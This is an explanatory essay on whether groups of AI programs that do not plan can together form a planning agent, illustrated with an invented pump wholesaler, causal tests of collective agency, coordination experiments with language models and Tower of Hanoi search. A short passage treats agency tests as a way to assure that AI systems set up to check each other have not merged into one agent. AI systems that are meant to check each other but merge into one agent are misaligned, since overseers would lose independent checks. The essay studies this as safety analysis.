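# Can AI systems that do not plan add up to a planning agent?

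## What it means for a group of systems to plan

A planning agent uses a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and carries them out. It chooses actions because the model predicts that they lead to outcomes that rank highly under some objective. People plan in this sense, and so do some AI programs. Whether a group of AI systems can plan when no member has much ability to do so is a question about agency in general, but it also matters in practice. A business could hand all its work to narrow programs, and its owners might want to know whether those programs together form a system that plans.

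In an invented example, a wholesaler of garden pumps leaves its buying to four programs. A demand forecaster estimates how many pumps customers will want in each coming month. A price checker copies prices and delivery times from suppliers' websites. A ranking program takes a table of possible orders, from zero to 1,000 pumps in steps of 100, calculates a score for each row with a fixed formula, and sorts the rows. An order sender mails the top row to the supplier. A scaffold (ordinary code that calls AI models in a set order, passes results between them and stores those results) runs the four programs every night and fills in the table.

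One night in early March, after a dry winter, the forecaster predicts demand for 500 pumps in June. The price checker finds that delivery now takes twelve weeks, up from two. The warehouse holds 100 pumps. Each pump sold in June earns €30, and each one left over costs €5 in storage. Ordering nothing scores €3,000, ordering 400 scores €15,000, and ordering 800 scores €13,000, because 400 pumps would be left over. The order for 400 goes out. By June the other wholesalers have run out of pumps, and this one still has some to sell.

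A human buyer who did the same would have planned. But the forecaster has no data on orders, the price checker copies text, and the order sender mails whichever row it is given. The ranking program comes nearest to weighing courses of action, though it only does arithmetic on columns and would do the same whatever the columns described. All four are unplanning parts, meaning that they do not choose among courses of action by predicting and ranking the consequences, or do so only trivially. This leaves open whether the collective, meaning the four programs together with the scaffold that connects them, plans.

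### Carlsmith's definition

The definition of planning comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith describes planning as choosing actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria, using a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes. His main examples are familiar human ones, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down.

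Some people doubt that even humans plan in this sense. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by counting a system as a planner if what it does is "close enough", at some level of abstraction, to justify predicting its behaviour as though it used a model to choose actions that serve its objectives. The system can use any algorithm. It does not need to contain an explicit objective function, maximise expected utility, or have standing goals. A system that plans a single action once somebody gives it a task still qualifies.

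He classifies MuZero as a planner. It learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses the model to plan its moves. He does not classify thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires or balls rolling downhill as planners. He is undecided about some systems, including AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with flexible strategies over long stretches of play but may not represent their long-term consequences. Writing a business plan on request does not by itself make a language model a planner, since the model need not be writing it to further any objective of its own.

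The standard separates planners from thermostats only if it requires predictions to hold up in unfamiliar circumstances too. In ordinary conditions, "It is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior rather well. But if someone puts a candle under the sensor, the thermostat lets the house freeze. A system that used a decent model of the house to keep it warm would not do that.

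Carlsmith explicitly leaves open the possibility that a planner consists of many interacting systems, none of which plans. He was responding in part to Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of narrow services. Leaving the possibility open does not show that such a planner can exist, but Carlsmith also gives a toy example in which a suite of modules does the strategic planning of a chief executive although no module plans. He presents this as something one could build and reports no working version.

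### The argument from neurons

Something that plans can consist entirely of parts that do not plan, as the human brain shows. Carlsmith puts the brain at roughly 100 billion neurons, each firing at most some hundreds of times a second. A neuron fires or stays silent depending on the signals that reach it, and it has no model of San Francisco or criteria for a good trip. Carlsmith also writes that all complex cognition breaks down into many much simpler "if-thens", so finding that a behaviour consists of if-thens does not settle whether it resembles planning a journey.

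A person can plan even though no single neuron does, so a group of AI systems might plan even if none of its members does. But combining many parts does not always produce planning. A liver has many cells and does not plan. A person under general anaesthesia stops planning, even though the neurons are the same and in the same places. Whether a group plans depends on how its parts affect one another at the time. Judging whether a particular group of AI systems plans therefore requires examining the connections between them, rather than just counting the systems or listing their abilities.

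The programs also differ from neurons in that evolution and years of learning fitted neurons to one another, whereas the wholesaler's programs may come from four vendors who never met. A random assortment of programs is therefore unlikely to plan. This difference matters less when somebody designs the connections, as in the scaffold.

The author does not seem to have planned the purchase, although she decided which orders appear in the table and the formula for ranking them. She did not foresee the shortage and may have left the firm years ago, and the number 400 came from that night's figures. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, were in the same position. As Carlsmith observes, they did not foresee every move it made, and it would be odd to conclude that they had planned those moves themselves.

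### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The programs planned the purchase" can mean only that the outcome looks planned. Suppose a wholesaler's software orders 400 pumps every March because a clerk once typed in that number. If there is a shortage in June, the wholesaler has the same pumps it would have had if the software had planned for the shortage, but nothing in the software represented June. An as-if agent looks like a planner more consistently than this. It is a system whose behaviour people can predict well by treating it as pursuing a goal, whatever goes on inside it. A thermostat is an as-if agent in ordinary conditions.

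The sentence can also mean that the collective carries out planning, in that the predicted results of the options determine which option it takes. The purchase alone is poor evidence of this. Better evidence is what would have happened with a different forecast. If the forecaster had put June demand at 200, the four programs would have ordered 100 pumps, while the clerk's number would have stayed at 400.

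A third meaning, the most demanding, is that the collective also commits itself to plans that constrain its later choices. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the classic account of such commitment in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday not only wants and expects to go but also treats the matter as settled, and does not reopen it without good reason. She has to work out how to reach the airport, and she no longer considers a dentist's appointment for Friday, however convenient, because it clashes with the flight. Bratman's explanation is that people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans help with both problems, and people usually start with partial plans and fill them in as they go.

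The wholesaler's programs have no such intentions. They start afresh every night, so if Tuesday's order fails to go out, Wednesday's run may pick a different quantity from a different supplier. The scaffold could instead store an adopted plan for 400 pumps in March, extra warehouse space in May, and a price promotion in June. Later runs would reject any order that would overfill the space, add renting the space to the to-do list, and reopen the plan only if the forecast moved by more than a fifth. This would reproduce the main functions that Bratman gives to intentions, although no individual part of the system would plan.

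A collective can plan without being committed to following through, since Carlsmith's definition covers a system that plans one action at a time. Commitment matters in longer projects, where an early step is worthless unless someone or something follows it up later.

### Four conditions

If one applies the definition to a collective, and adds that its choices must stand up to unfamiliar circumstances, four conditions result:

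1. The collective has a model of what its options lead to.
2. It has a stable objective.
3. It selects actions by means of both.
4. It revises them suitably when circumstances are new.

These overlap with the conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set for a group agent, an organised collective with beliefs and goals of its own.

The *model* has to link options to results, such as "if the wholesaler orders 400 pumps now, it will have 500 on hand in June". A demand forecast alone doesn't do this, because it predicts what customers will want whatever the wholesaler does. None of the four programs contains the link. The scaffold creates it by putting the forecast, the stock level and the delivery time into one row of the table. By contrast, the rule "if the June forecast exceeds 400, order 400" uses a forecast without representing what ordering would bring about.

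The *objective* in the case is the ranking formula, €30 for each sale less €5 for each pump left over. It has to stay the same from the choice through the steps that carry it out, and the parts must not work against each other. Suppose the order sender came from a supplier's software company and secretly added 10% to every order. Purchases would follow the wholesaler's formula only in part, and it would be hard to say what the collective's objective was. Carlsmith is more lenient, since he does not assume that a planner's objectives stay constant across circumstances. "Stable" need only mean stable for as long as the plan lasts.

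A collective plans only if it uses both its model and its objective to *select* actions. If the ranked table goes to a manager's inbox, where nobody opens it, and the order sender repeats last month's order, the collective has a model and an objective, but neither affects what it buys.

The wholesaler's software does worst at *revision*. It copes when delivery times change, because the table has a column for them. But if the water company banned garden watering in May, with 400 pumps on their way, a human buyer would try to cancel the order or find a builder who needs pumps. The forecaster, working from past sales and rainfall, would predict a record summer, and the programs would order more. The four programs do plan, in a very small way, but only within the circumstances that the columns cover. In other circumstances they fail like the thermostat with the candle under its sensor.

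That verdict is a matter of degree. Carlsmith says that resemblance to human planning varies along several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agency more generally by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and give each system a profile instead of a single score. The pump buyers would score fairly high on autonomy, since no person approves the orders, and very low on generality. AlphaGo plans far better than they do, but only when playing Go.

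### How far "no part plans" holds today

Parts vary in the same way, and many AI systems now in use do plan. In 2021 Carlsmith could leave it open whether a system like GPT-3, an early large language model, planned anything. Since then, such models have become able to complete far longer tasks alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task that it predicts an AI agent will complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file lists a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026.

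The tasks are mostly software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. It is hard to see how an agent could finish such a job without choosing steps based on what they will lead to, but, as with AlphaStar, long, skilled performance does not prove planning.

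Researchers disagree about how well these results carry over to ordinary work. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites figures from inside AI companies, where agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Agents can manage longer tasks at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The disagreement is about how reliably agents complete long tasks, but a system that finishes a third of these research tasks unaided is very probably doing non-trivial planning. A firm whose departments are frontier agents therefore mainly raises the question of how planners combine.

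The premise that no part plans fits small models, single calls to a model, and narrow services like the demand forecaster. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough measure for single calls. It tested models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). Under that restriction, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answer half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

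The three-minute and 12-hour figures cannot be compared fairly, because the tasks differ and the agents in METR's tests may reason in writing as much as they like. But METR tests each model inside a scaffold that supplies tools and manages a loop of many calls. What counts as a part therefore depends on the level of description. The same frontier agent is one planning part of a firm and also a collective of model calls, each of which may plan very little.

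## How to test whether a group is one agent

People often speak of a group as one agent, saying that a country wants lower tariffs or that a company has a new strategy, though they could instead describe the ministers, departments and clerks. With a firm of AI systems, this way of speaking might be shorthand, or it might be the best available way to predict what the firm will do next. Philosophers have proposed tests for telling these cases apart, and researchers have recently turned some of them into calculations and experiments.

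### Two tests from philosophy

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. An observer can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, and an alarm clock from what its makers designed it to do. With a chess opponent, it usually works better to assume that she wants to win, can see the board, and will pick a sensible move. Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance. On his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that this method reliably predicts.

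The method works for groups as well as individuals. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* applies it to agents made of other agents, such as corporations and their departments. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from agents that happen to be near each other, so he checks whether modelling the collective as an agent is useful. A crowd leaving a stadium fails this test because a map of the exits predicts its movements better than any goal would. The pump wholesaler's four programs do fairly well, since someone who knows the stock, the forecast and the delivery time can predict the order by working out what a sensible buyer would do, without reading any code.

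In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit look at how the group is organised. They count a group as an agent in its own right if it has representational states (a view of how things are), motivational states (a view of how things should be), and the capacity to process these and act on them. The members need not share the group's views. Taking a majority vote on each question can leave the group with incoherent views, so List and Pettit put great weight on its procedures.

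Their standard is stricter than Dennett's, since something in the organisation has to function as a belief or a goal. A group that only behaves as if it were an agent could meet Dennett's standard without that. But neither test comes with a way to measure whether a group passes. It is unclear how accurate predictions made from the intentional stance must be, or what to compare them with, and how to find a motivational state in a network of programs.

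### Why it is too easy to find a goal

Finding a utility function that a group always maximises is not enough to show that the group is one agent, because such a function always exists. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. If it gives every outcome the same number, such as 5, then anything maximises it, including a crowd or a brick on a table. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that describing the brick this way yields no false predictions only because it yields no real predictions.

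One remedy is to require that the system's action was the only best choice under the supposed beliefs and goals. This rules out a constant utility function, which makes every choice equally good. A reader's comment on Kulveit's post develops this idea with a small example. Two players can each show heads, show tails, or flip a coin, and both flip. Flipping could be the only best choice for each player, for instance if she wants to match the other and believes that the other would always foil a fixed choice. But even if both players are agents by this test, the pair is not, because for any values assigned to the four possible results, some fixed pair of faces does at least as well as two coin flips.

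*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this test, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is ideal for blocking the water, but it fails the test because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

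The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and going left only 30%, so it goes right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it starts going left. It also learns to go left if the cheese stays usually on the right but the ice makes it slip three times in four. With both changes, it goes right again. A mouse that simply preferred going right would go right in every case.

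To find out what the mouse wants, Kenton and colleagues cut links in the causal chain. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. This shows that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

### Replacing the parts with one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to groups. They compare a detailed causal model of the parts with a coarse model in which one agent takes the parts' place. In outline, the test has four steps:

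1. Model each part in detail: what it observes, what it does, and how its policy depends on the way the rest of the system works.
2. Build the coarse model with a single decision-maker.
3. Write a translation that links variables in the detailed model to variables in the coarse one, and changes in the detailed model to changes in the coarse one.
4. Make a change in the detailed model and see what the parts do. Make the translated change in the coarse model and see what the single agent does. The results must match, with the same probabilities, for every change that the translation covers.

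The group counts as a collective agent if the models match and the single decision-maker in the coarse model always responds in the best way for some utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues add that a *non-trivial* agent's policy must differ between at least two situations, which excludes the brick.

The test can also show that someone has attributed the wrong goal to the group. Suppose a new tax turns the €30 profit on each garden pump into a €10 loss. An agent that maximised the wholesaler's profit would stop buying, but the ranking formula still uses the €30 figure, so the four programs order 400 pumps as before. This rules out the claim that the programs maximise profit, but is consistent with their maximising €30 per sale less €5 per leftover pump.

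The main worked example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) picks actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a single-step version in which neither component has the objective of getting the reward. The actor's only objective is a high score from the critic. The critic's only objective is accuracy, so it does equally well by correctly predicting no reward or a large one.

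Together, though, the actor and critic choose the action more likely to bring reward. Suppose action A leads to a good state 30% of the time and action B 80% of the time. The good state pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic gives A a score of 0.41 (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) and B a score of 0.76, so the actor picks B. A single agent trying to maximise reward would do the same calculation and also pick B. If the two actions swapped effects, the scores would swap too, and both systems would pick A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for any probabilities, so the actor and critic together pass the test as one agent that maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested modelling the system as one agent but had not argued for it.

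The one-agent model helps analysts avoid a mistake about the system's incentives. If an analyst draws the critic as the only agent, standard methods imply that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although in practice it influences both.

The translation in this proof covers changes to the actions, the states and the rewards, but not to the critic. If somebody replaced the critic with a random number generator, the actor would follow the random numbers and the system would stop pursuing reward. The proof also assumes that both components have finished adapting to each other, so it doesn't describe what they do while they are still learning.

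Agents that share a goal do not necessarily form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff of 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so modeling them as one agent fails. The model works if each agent assumes that the other will adapt, so whether they form one agent depends on how they reason about each other.

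### Voting countries

Exact matches are rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, to measure how closely a group resembles an agent. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The researchers then changed individual citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new voting results.

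A neural network had to translate these 1,000 individual changes into one change in the preferences of each country. If a country behaves like a single agent, its new preferences should predict how much it pollutes. As a baseline, the researchers predicted that nothing would change. They compared three voting systems:

| Voting system | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
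|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to do so honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit. The good result is unsurprising because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same mathematical form as the utility function the researchers gave each country. Median voting is a more informative test because a country that used it was not guaranteed to resemble an agent.

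With a random dictator, the system draws one citizen and applies that citizen's preferences. Each dictator is an agent, but the country's objective changes with every draw. Some of the forecast error comes from the random draw, and no forecast could remove it. Still, forecasts that treated these countries as agents did slightly worse than forecasts that assumed nothing would change.

The same citizens can therefore form a country that closely resembles one agent or a country that does not, depending on the rules that combine their votes. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is idealised. It shows that rules can turn agents into a larger agent, but because its citizens choose their votes rationally, it does not directly test whether rules can do the same with parts that are not agents.

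### Parts that never adapt

A result that the paper labels Proposition 16 bears more directly on simple parts. It gives conditions under which a group *cannot* be a non-trivial agent:

- The coarse model matches the detailed one, and every change that one could make to the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed model.
- The coarse model keeps all the distinctions in the information that feeds the group's decision.
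- No part of the supposed agent ever changes its policy in response to how the rest of the system works.

The proof compares any two situations in the coarse model. Some change to the detailed model produces each one. The parts have the same policies in both situations, and the coarse model has lost none of their information, so the supposed agent also has the same policy in both. Since this holds for any two situations, the supposed agent never adapts and is at most a trivial agent.

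Without the condition about information, a group can seem to change its policy when none of its programs has changed. Suppose the coarse model of the pump wholesaler has a single entry for "normal season" that covers both two-week and twelve-week deliveries, and the programs order different amounts in the two cases. If suppliers slow down, the coarse buyer seems to have changed its policy for normal seasons, although every program is doing what it always did.

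Proposition 16 applies only to groups in which no part adapts. It does not rule out an agent made of parts that do not plan, because a part can adapt without planning. A forecaster that refits its curve to last month's sales and a program that repeats whatever worked last time both adapt, but neither predicts and ranks the consequences of its options. Having an adaptive part does not make a group an agent, but the actor-critic system shows that adaptive parts can form an agent with a goal that none of them has.

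Most AI models in use today are frozen, meaning that their internal numbers (the weights) no longer change after training. If this ruled out a network of models as an agent, it would also rule out many single systems. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement is in general not an agent once training stops, because it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. In their sense, the agent is the policy together with the training process. They treat thermostats the same way, because a thermostat will not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Carlsmith counts MuZero as a planner, but a frozen MuZero would keep using its old model of chess if somebody changed how the knights move. A system can therefore fail this test of agency and still plan within the circumstances it was trained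 for.

An analyst also has some freedom in deciding what counts as a change of policy. The wholesaler's price checker copies delivery times from a website. If the analyst treats the delivery time as one more thing that the programs observe, their policy is fixed and Proposition 16 applies. If she treats it as part of how the world turns orders into stock, the same programs change policy whenever suppliers slow down, and the proposition does not apply. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, similarly object that the method of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in one version of a mouse example and none in another, although the two are essentially the same causal model. They instead propose a continuous measure of goal-directedness, based on how accurately behaviour can be predicted by assuming a goal.

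Language models make this a practical problem. Their weights are frozen, but adding to the prompt that deliveries now take twelve weeks may change how they act. Several frozen models that keep a shared file of notes can also change their joint behaviour as the file changes. Whether Proposition 16 applies to them depends on whether the analyst counts the file as something the models observe or as part of their policy. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like Proposition 16 will one day give assurance that AI systems set up to check each other have not become one agent. They describe it as a first example and call for a more complete theory.

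### Measuring coordination in groups of language models

To apply the causal test, researchers must be able to change parts of the system or simulate such changes. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead uses the record of what the members did to test whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. He measures synergy, which is information that several things carry jointly but not separately. For example, a hallway light with two switches might be on when the switches point in different directions and off when they point the same way. Someone would then need to see both switches to know whether the light is on, because either one alone gives no information about it.

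In one set of experiments, ten copies of a language model play a guessing game. Each guesses a whole number, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The players cannot communicate, do not know how many of them there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 63 and everyone guesses 6, the total is too low. If everyone then moves to 7, it is too high, and the group can swing back and forth forever. The group can reach 63 only if the players don't all guess the same number, for example if three guess 7 and seven guess 6.

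Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, 200 for each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the rules. The second also gave each player a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other players might do.

One of Riedl's measures takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts the sum of how well each of the ten players' current guesses predicts it. A positive result means that the group as a whole contains information about its own future that the individual players do not. He compared the results with those from data in which he had shuffled either the players' identities or the timing between them.

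He found signs of synergy with all three prompts by pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of the groups were statistically significant individually at the usual threshold, no more than expected by chance, but the combined result was overwhelmingly significant. Synergy alone was not a sign of good teamwork, since the plain groups had plenty of it but little coordination. The guesses of three players together reliably predicted the group's next error only when players were told to think about others, and those groups also had the most stable differences between players. Even in those groups, the coordination came from pairs of players, and adding a third to the best pair gave almost no further information.

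Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several players share) predicted success by itself. Groups with both did better, which fits the idea that members have to agree on a goal and contribute different things.

The results varied with the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mostly failed to escape the back-and-forth swings. Players based on Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes fell into endless loops trying to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

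Studies of multi-agent systems often explain good results by saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that they should support this claim with measurements such as Riedl's. These measurements can show that a group is well integrated, but such a group may not be pursuing anything. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in very simple systems. He tested only one game. His players were also language models that could reason about one another, so the experiment does not show what a group can do when its members do not plan.

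### Does a capable group contain a model of the world?

The tests so far concern goals and coordination, but planning also needs a model of what actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent must have such a model, at least in the sense that someone could reconstruct it from the agent's choices.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.7, and the agent chooses between two goals by pressing a button. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if at most *k* of the next 100 deliveries are on time, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if more than *k* are. The right button is the better bet when *k* is 50, and the left is better when *k* is 90. A competent agent switches when *k* passes about 70. By varying *k*, the experimenter can infer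 the agent's estimate of the probability, even if the agent never states it. The experimenter can do the same for every action in every state.

The theorem states how accurate the recovered model has to be. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Let *n* be the greatest number of successive sub-goals in the tasks that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of *P* is then at most

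√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if *P* is 0.7 and an agent achieves goals with up to 101 sub-goals at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the model's error is at most about 0.07. This limit shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

An agent that aims only at the next state is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. They also tested the method in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, where it recovered a good model on average even though the trained agent failed completely at some goals.

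The theorem could apply to a group because it concerns how actions depend on goals and past events, whatever produces those actions. A group that accepts goals and acts on them has a joint policy in this sense. If every part aims only at the next step, there may be no model to recover from any single part. But if the group reliably achieves varied goals that take many steps, its joint policy must still contain a model, spread across the parts and the connections between them.

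Real groups may not meet the theorem's assumptions, though. The original proof requires an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random, but each member of a group usually sees only a little, and language models often choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate than it would be for an agent that did not randomise. The paper also shows that an agent need not be as general as the original theorem assumed.

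Generality is a harder requirement for groups of narrow systems. The pump programs have a single goal built into a formula, so nobody can give them another, such as betting on late deliveries. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, although they do have a small model in the scaffold's table. It would be much more likely to apply to a group of specialists that accepted almost any business task and usually completed it. The group would also have to perform nearly as well as the best possible policy in its environment, and poor communication between the parts could prevent that.

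### Why acting like an agent does not prove planning

A group that passes all these tests still might not plan. Passing them shows that its behaviour is easy to predict from a goal, that a one-agent model matches it under every change, and that an experimenter can recover a model of the world from its choices. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy contains such a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and situation would contain the same model, but it would never compare the results of two actions.

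The actor-critic system shows how this can happen. The critic can learn the value of action B by averaging the rewards that followed it, without representing the good state or the bad one. If the actions swap effects, the critic needs new trials to correct its estimate, whereas a planner told about the swap could work out the better action at once. The causal tests do not separate these cases, because they compare behaviour after the parts have finished adapting. To tell planning from trial and error, an analyst has to examine behaviour in new circumstances, before the parts have adapted to them.

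Researchers who study neural networks sometimes alter what a network represents about its situation and check whether its choices change to match. She can quickly run a similar test on the pump programs by lowering the June forecast in the scaffold's table. When she does, the order shrinks, even though the real customers have stayed the same.

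## Splitting a planning procedure among parts that do not plan

Planning programs usually work by searching. They list the available actions, predict where each one would lead, score the results and keep the best. A designer can assign each of these steps to a different part, so that no part plans, although the whole system might. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle long used in AI research on planning, is small enough that a reader can check this by hand.

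### Three disks and three programs

The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the left peg, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, this takes at least seven moves.

Suppose that three programs share the work:

- The *lister* takes a position and lists the legal moves.
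- The *predictor* takes a position and a move, and returns the next position.
- The *scorer* takes a position and adds up points for the disks on the right peg: 4 for the large disk, 2 for the medium one and 1 for the small one.

A scaffold passes positions back and forth between the lister and the predictor until it has every possible sequence of four moves. The scorer scores the position at the end of each sequence, and the scaffold plays the sequence with the highest score. It then searches again from the new position. It stops as soon as it finds a position worth 7 points, which means the puzzle is solved.

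There are 46 sequences of four moves from the start, including those that undo an earlier move. Only one gets the large disk to the right peg, which scores 4 points. The best of the others get the medium and small disks there, which scores 3. So the scaffold plays the 4-point sequence, and its second search finds the last three moves.

| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
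| Start | large, medium, small | – | – | 0 |
| 1. Small to right | large, medium | – | small | 1 |
| 2. Medium to middle | large | medium | small | 1 |
| 3. Small to middle | large | medium, small | – | 0 |
| 4. Large to right | – | medium, small | large | 4 |
| 5. Small to left | small | medium | large | 4 |
| 6. Medium to right | small | – | large, medium | 6 |
| 7. Small to right | – | – | large, medium, small | 7 |

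The third move takes the small disk off the right peg and lowers the score from 1 to 0. It is a good move only because it lets the large disk move on the next turn. None of the three programs contains this reason. The lister lists the move with two others and does not rank them, the predictor computes the results of good and bad moves in the same way, and the scorer rates the resulting position no higher than the start.

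If the scaffold looks only one move ahead, the same three programs never solve the puzzle. They move the small disk to the right and the medium disk to the middle. Moving the small disk would now lose a point, so they move the medium disk back to the left, then to the middle again, and so on forever. The difference in planning therefore comes from how the scaffold combines the programs.

The group also copes with changes it has never met. Two searches are enough from any of the puzzle's 27 possible positions. If somebody edits the scorer to give points for the middle peg, the next search starts by moving the small disk to the middle, and the tower ends up there. The group needs no practice to adapt, whereas an actor-critic system learns by trial and error. Within the puzzle, the group therefore meets all four conditions for planning.

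### Is the scaffold the planner?

One could object that the scaffold does the planning, because it compares the sequences and chooses one. If so, the group contains a planner, and the example shows only that a planner can use helpers.

But the scaffold does not contain the puzzle's rules, cannot tell what a move does, and has no preference for any peg. It picks the option with the largest number, whatever the numbers measure, and without other programs it has nothing to compare. The same loop plans deliveries if it is given one program that lists lorry routes, another that predicts arrival times and a third that scores fuel costs. People also rely on maps and calculators when they plan, but a driver with a map knows where she wants to go and roughly what driving there involves.

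The planner is the scaffold together with the programs it calls, which is just another name for the collective.

A designer could do without a central loop. The lister could send each move directly to the predictor. The predictor could send the resulting position back to the lister or, after four moves, on to the scorer. The scorer could then write its results into a sorted table. The same sequence would rank first, although no part would be running the search.

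The objection is right that the search did not arise by itself. Whoever wrote the loop knew how to plan and built that knowledge into the connections. Chess programs have long worked similarly, with one routine that generates moves and another that scores positions, and few people would call a chess program a group. But someone who tested the three Hanoi programs separately would find no planning, and could easily overlook the line of ordinary code that makes the search look four moves ahead instead of one.

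### The Modular Agentic Planner

Researchers have built similar systems out of language models. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), Mondal, Webb and Momennejad made the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) from copies of GPT-4. The 2025 version in *Nature Communications*, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, explains that they built MAP because language models could often carry out each component of planning on its own but struggled to coordinate them towards a goal. For example, a model might plan a route through a door that did not exist, even though, when asked separately, it would correctly answer that the two rooms were not connected.

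MAP has six modules. Each is a separate copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and at most three worked examples. In the full version, used for the Tower of Hanoi, the calls run as follows:

1. The TaskDecomposer receives the position and the goal, and proposes a subgoal on the way.
2. The Actor proposes two moves towards the subgoal.
3. The Monitor checks the moves against the rules. If a move breaks one, the Monitor explains the mistake and the Actor tries again.
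4. The Predictor works out the position that each move leads to.
5. The Actor, Monitor and Predictor repeat their work from each new position, so that the search covers two moves. The Evaluator then estimates how far each final position is from the subgoal.
6. The scaffold adds the first move of the best branch to the plan. The Orchestrator checks whether this reaches the subgoal. If not, the search starts again from the predicted position.

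After the subgoal, the modules pursue the final goal in the same way. MAP outputs its moves only when the plan is complete, so it searches only predicted positions.

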